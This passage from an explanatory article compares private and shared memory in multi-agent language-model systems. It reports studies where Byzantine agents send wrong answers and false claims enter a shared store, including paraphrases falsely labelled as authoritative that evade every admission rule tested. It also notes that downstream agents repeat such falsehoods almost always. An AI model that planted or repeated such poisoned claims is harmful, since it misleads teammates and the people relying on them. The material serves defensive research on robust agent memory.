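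The protocol did less to improve on what the strong agents could do alone. On the MATH problems, a vote based on 91 calls was right 80% of the time, while a single call to gpt-4o-mini was right 81% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol answered everything correctly before the agents communicated, and communication lowered its accuracy by seven points. The clearest gain was on MATH-500, where the small Qwen models all improved. The protocol is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which agents are strong.

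Its protection also depends on how well the agent judges answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could score correct answers low, discard them and stay wrong. The Byzantine agents in the tests sent poor answers without trying to make them convincing. Convincing wrong answers would be harder to filter, given how easily bad explanations swayed GPT-4o.

In Self-Anchored Consensus, agents check answers using their own judgement, without stored experience. This suits mathematics, because any competent agent can rework the problem. It would not help the robot at the door, which cannot work out by reasoning alone whether someone is in the room. To answer questions about past events or where things are, an agent needs a record of its own observations.

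### Private stores and shared stores

No published experiment seems to have measured how well language-model agents use a private memory to check a shared one. Studies that compare the two kinds of memory provide related evidence. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which harmful content spread more readily among agents with shared memory than among agents with independent memories.

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents work for six rounds on fictional scenarios and propose claims for a shared store. A separate agent, with no information of its own to check against the store, then answered questions from the store alone. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of cases with all four models.

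Li and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which claims an agent should keep private and which should enter the store. The table gives the results with Claude Opus 5.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything private | 0% | 0% |
| Share everything | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of the cited sources | 67% | 53% |
| A language model judges | 47% | 44% |
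| Two independent sources | 25% | 11% |
| Fresh, uncontradicted and from an authoritative type of source | 12% | 35% |

Requiring two independent sources rejected true claims even more often than false ones, presumably because a true discovery usually begins with one witness. The rule based on the type of source did best, but it relies on sources being labelled honestly. When a scenario needed an authoritative source but had none, agents using this rule never gave the correct answer. None of the practical rules reliably rejected false claims in all three forms tested: exact copies, paraphrases, and paraphrases labelled as authoritative.

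The agents also had no record of which stored claim had led to a new one, so a rule could not always detect repeated claims. An agent with a private log of its own observations could at least check whether it had itself seen what a claim described.

### What private memory costs

Private memory can lead an agent to reject correct reports when that memory is outdated. Suppose an agent is 95% sure where the food is, which gives its memory a log-odds weight of 2.94. The food moves, and teammates who are each right 80% of the time report the new place. Two independent reports have a combined weight of 2.77, so the agent still favors the old place and changes its mind only after the third. If it knew how often food moves, it would reduce the weight of its memory over time, but few agents have that information.

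Real ant colonies can get stuck in this way. They sometimes keep exploiting a poor food source that they found first, even after a better one appears. Biologists had usually attributed this to the strength of the first trail, but *Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies* (2016) found that the ants' memories are enough to cause it. Similarly, *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of language model agents in industry, reports that they tend to repeat past actions from similar tasks, which carries early mistakes and outdated memories into new decisions.

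Discoveries also spread more slowly among agents that trust their own memories. If every member of a group is 95% sure of the old place, the first two members to find a new one persuade nobody. Members without a memory of the place can speed this up, because a single report is enough to send them to look. Inexperienced ants do this when they follow a trail that experienced ants ignore. Once they have found food, their reports are first-hand and give the others new evidence.

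When an agent is lost, its private knowledge is lost too, whereas a trace left on a door remains. Agents can reduce this loss by publishing copies of what they observe, without making their original records less independent. A record loses its independence when the agent changes it to reflect shared information, so a safer design would keep first-hand observations in a log that only the agent's own sensors can write to.

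A published copy of a lost member's findings only partly replaces that member. If the robot that searched the third floor breaks down, its findings survive on the shared floor plan, but no other robot has its own memory of that floor. If an entry about the floor is false, or becomes false later, another robot can discover this only by going there to look.
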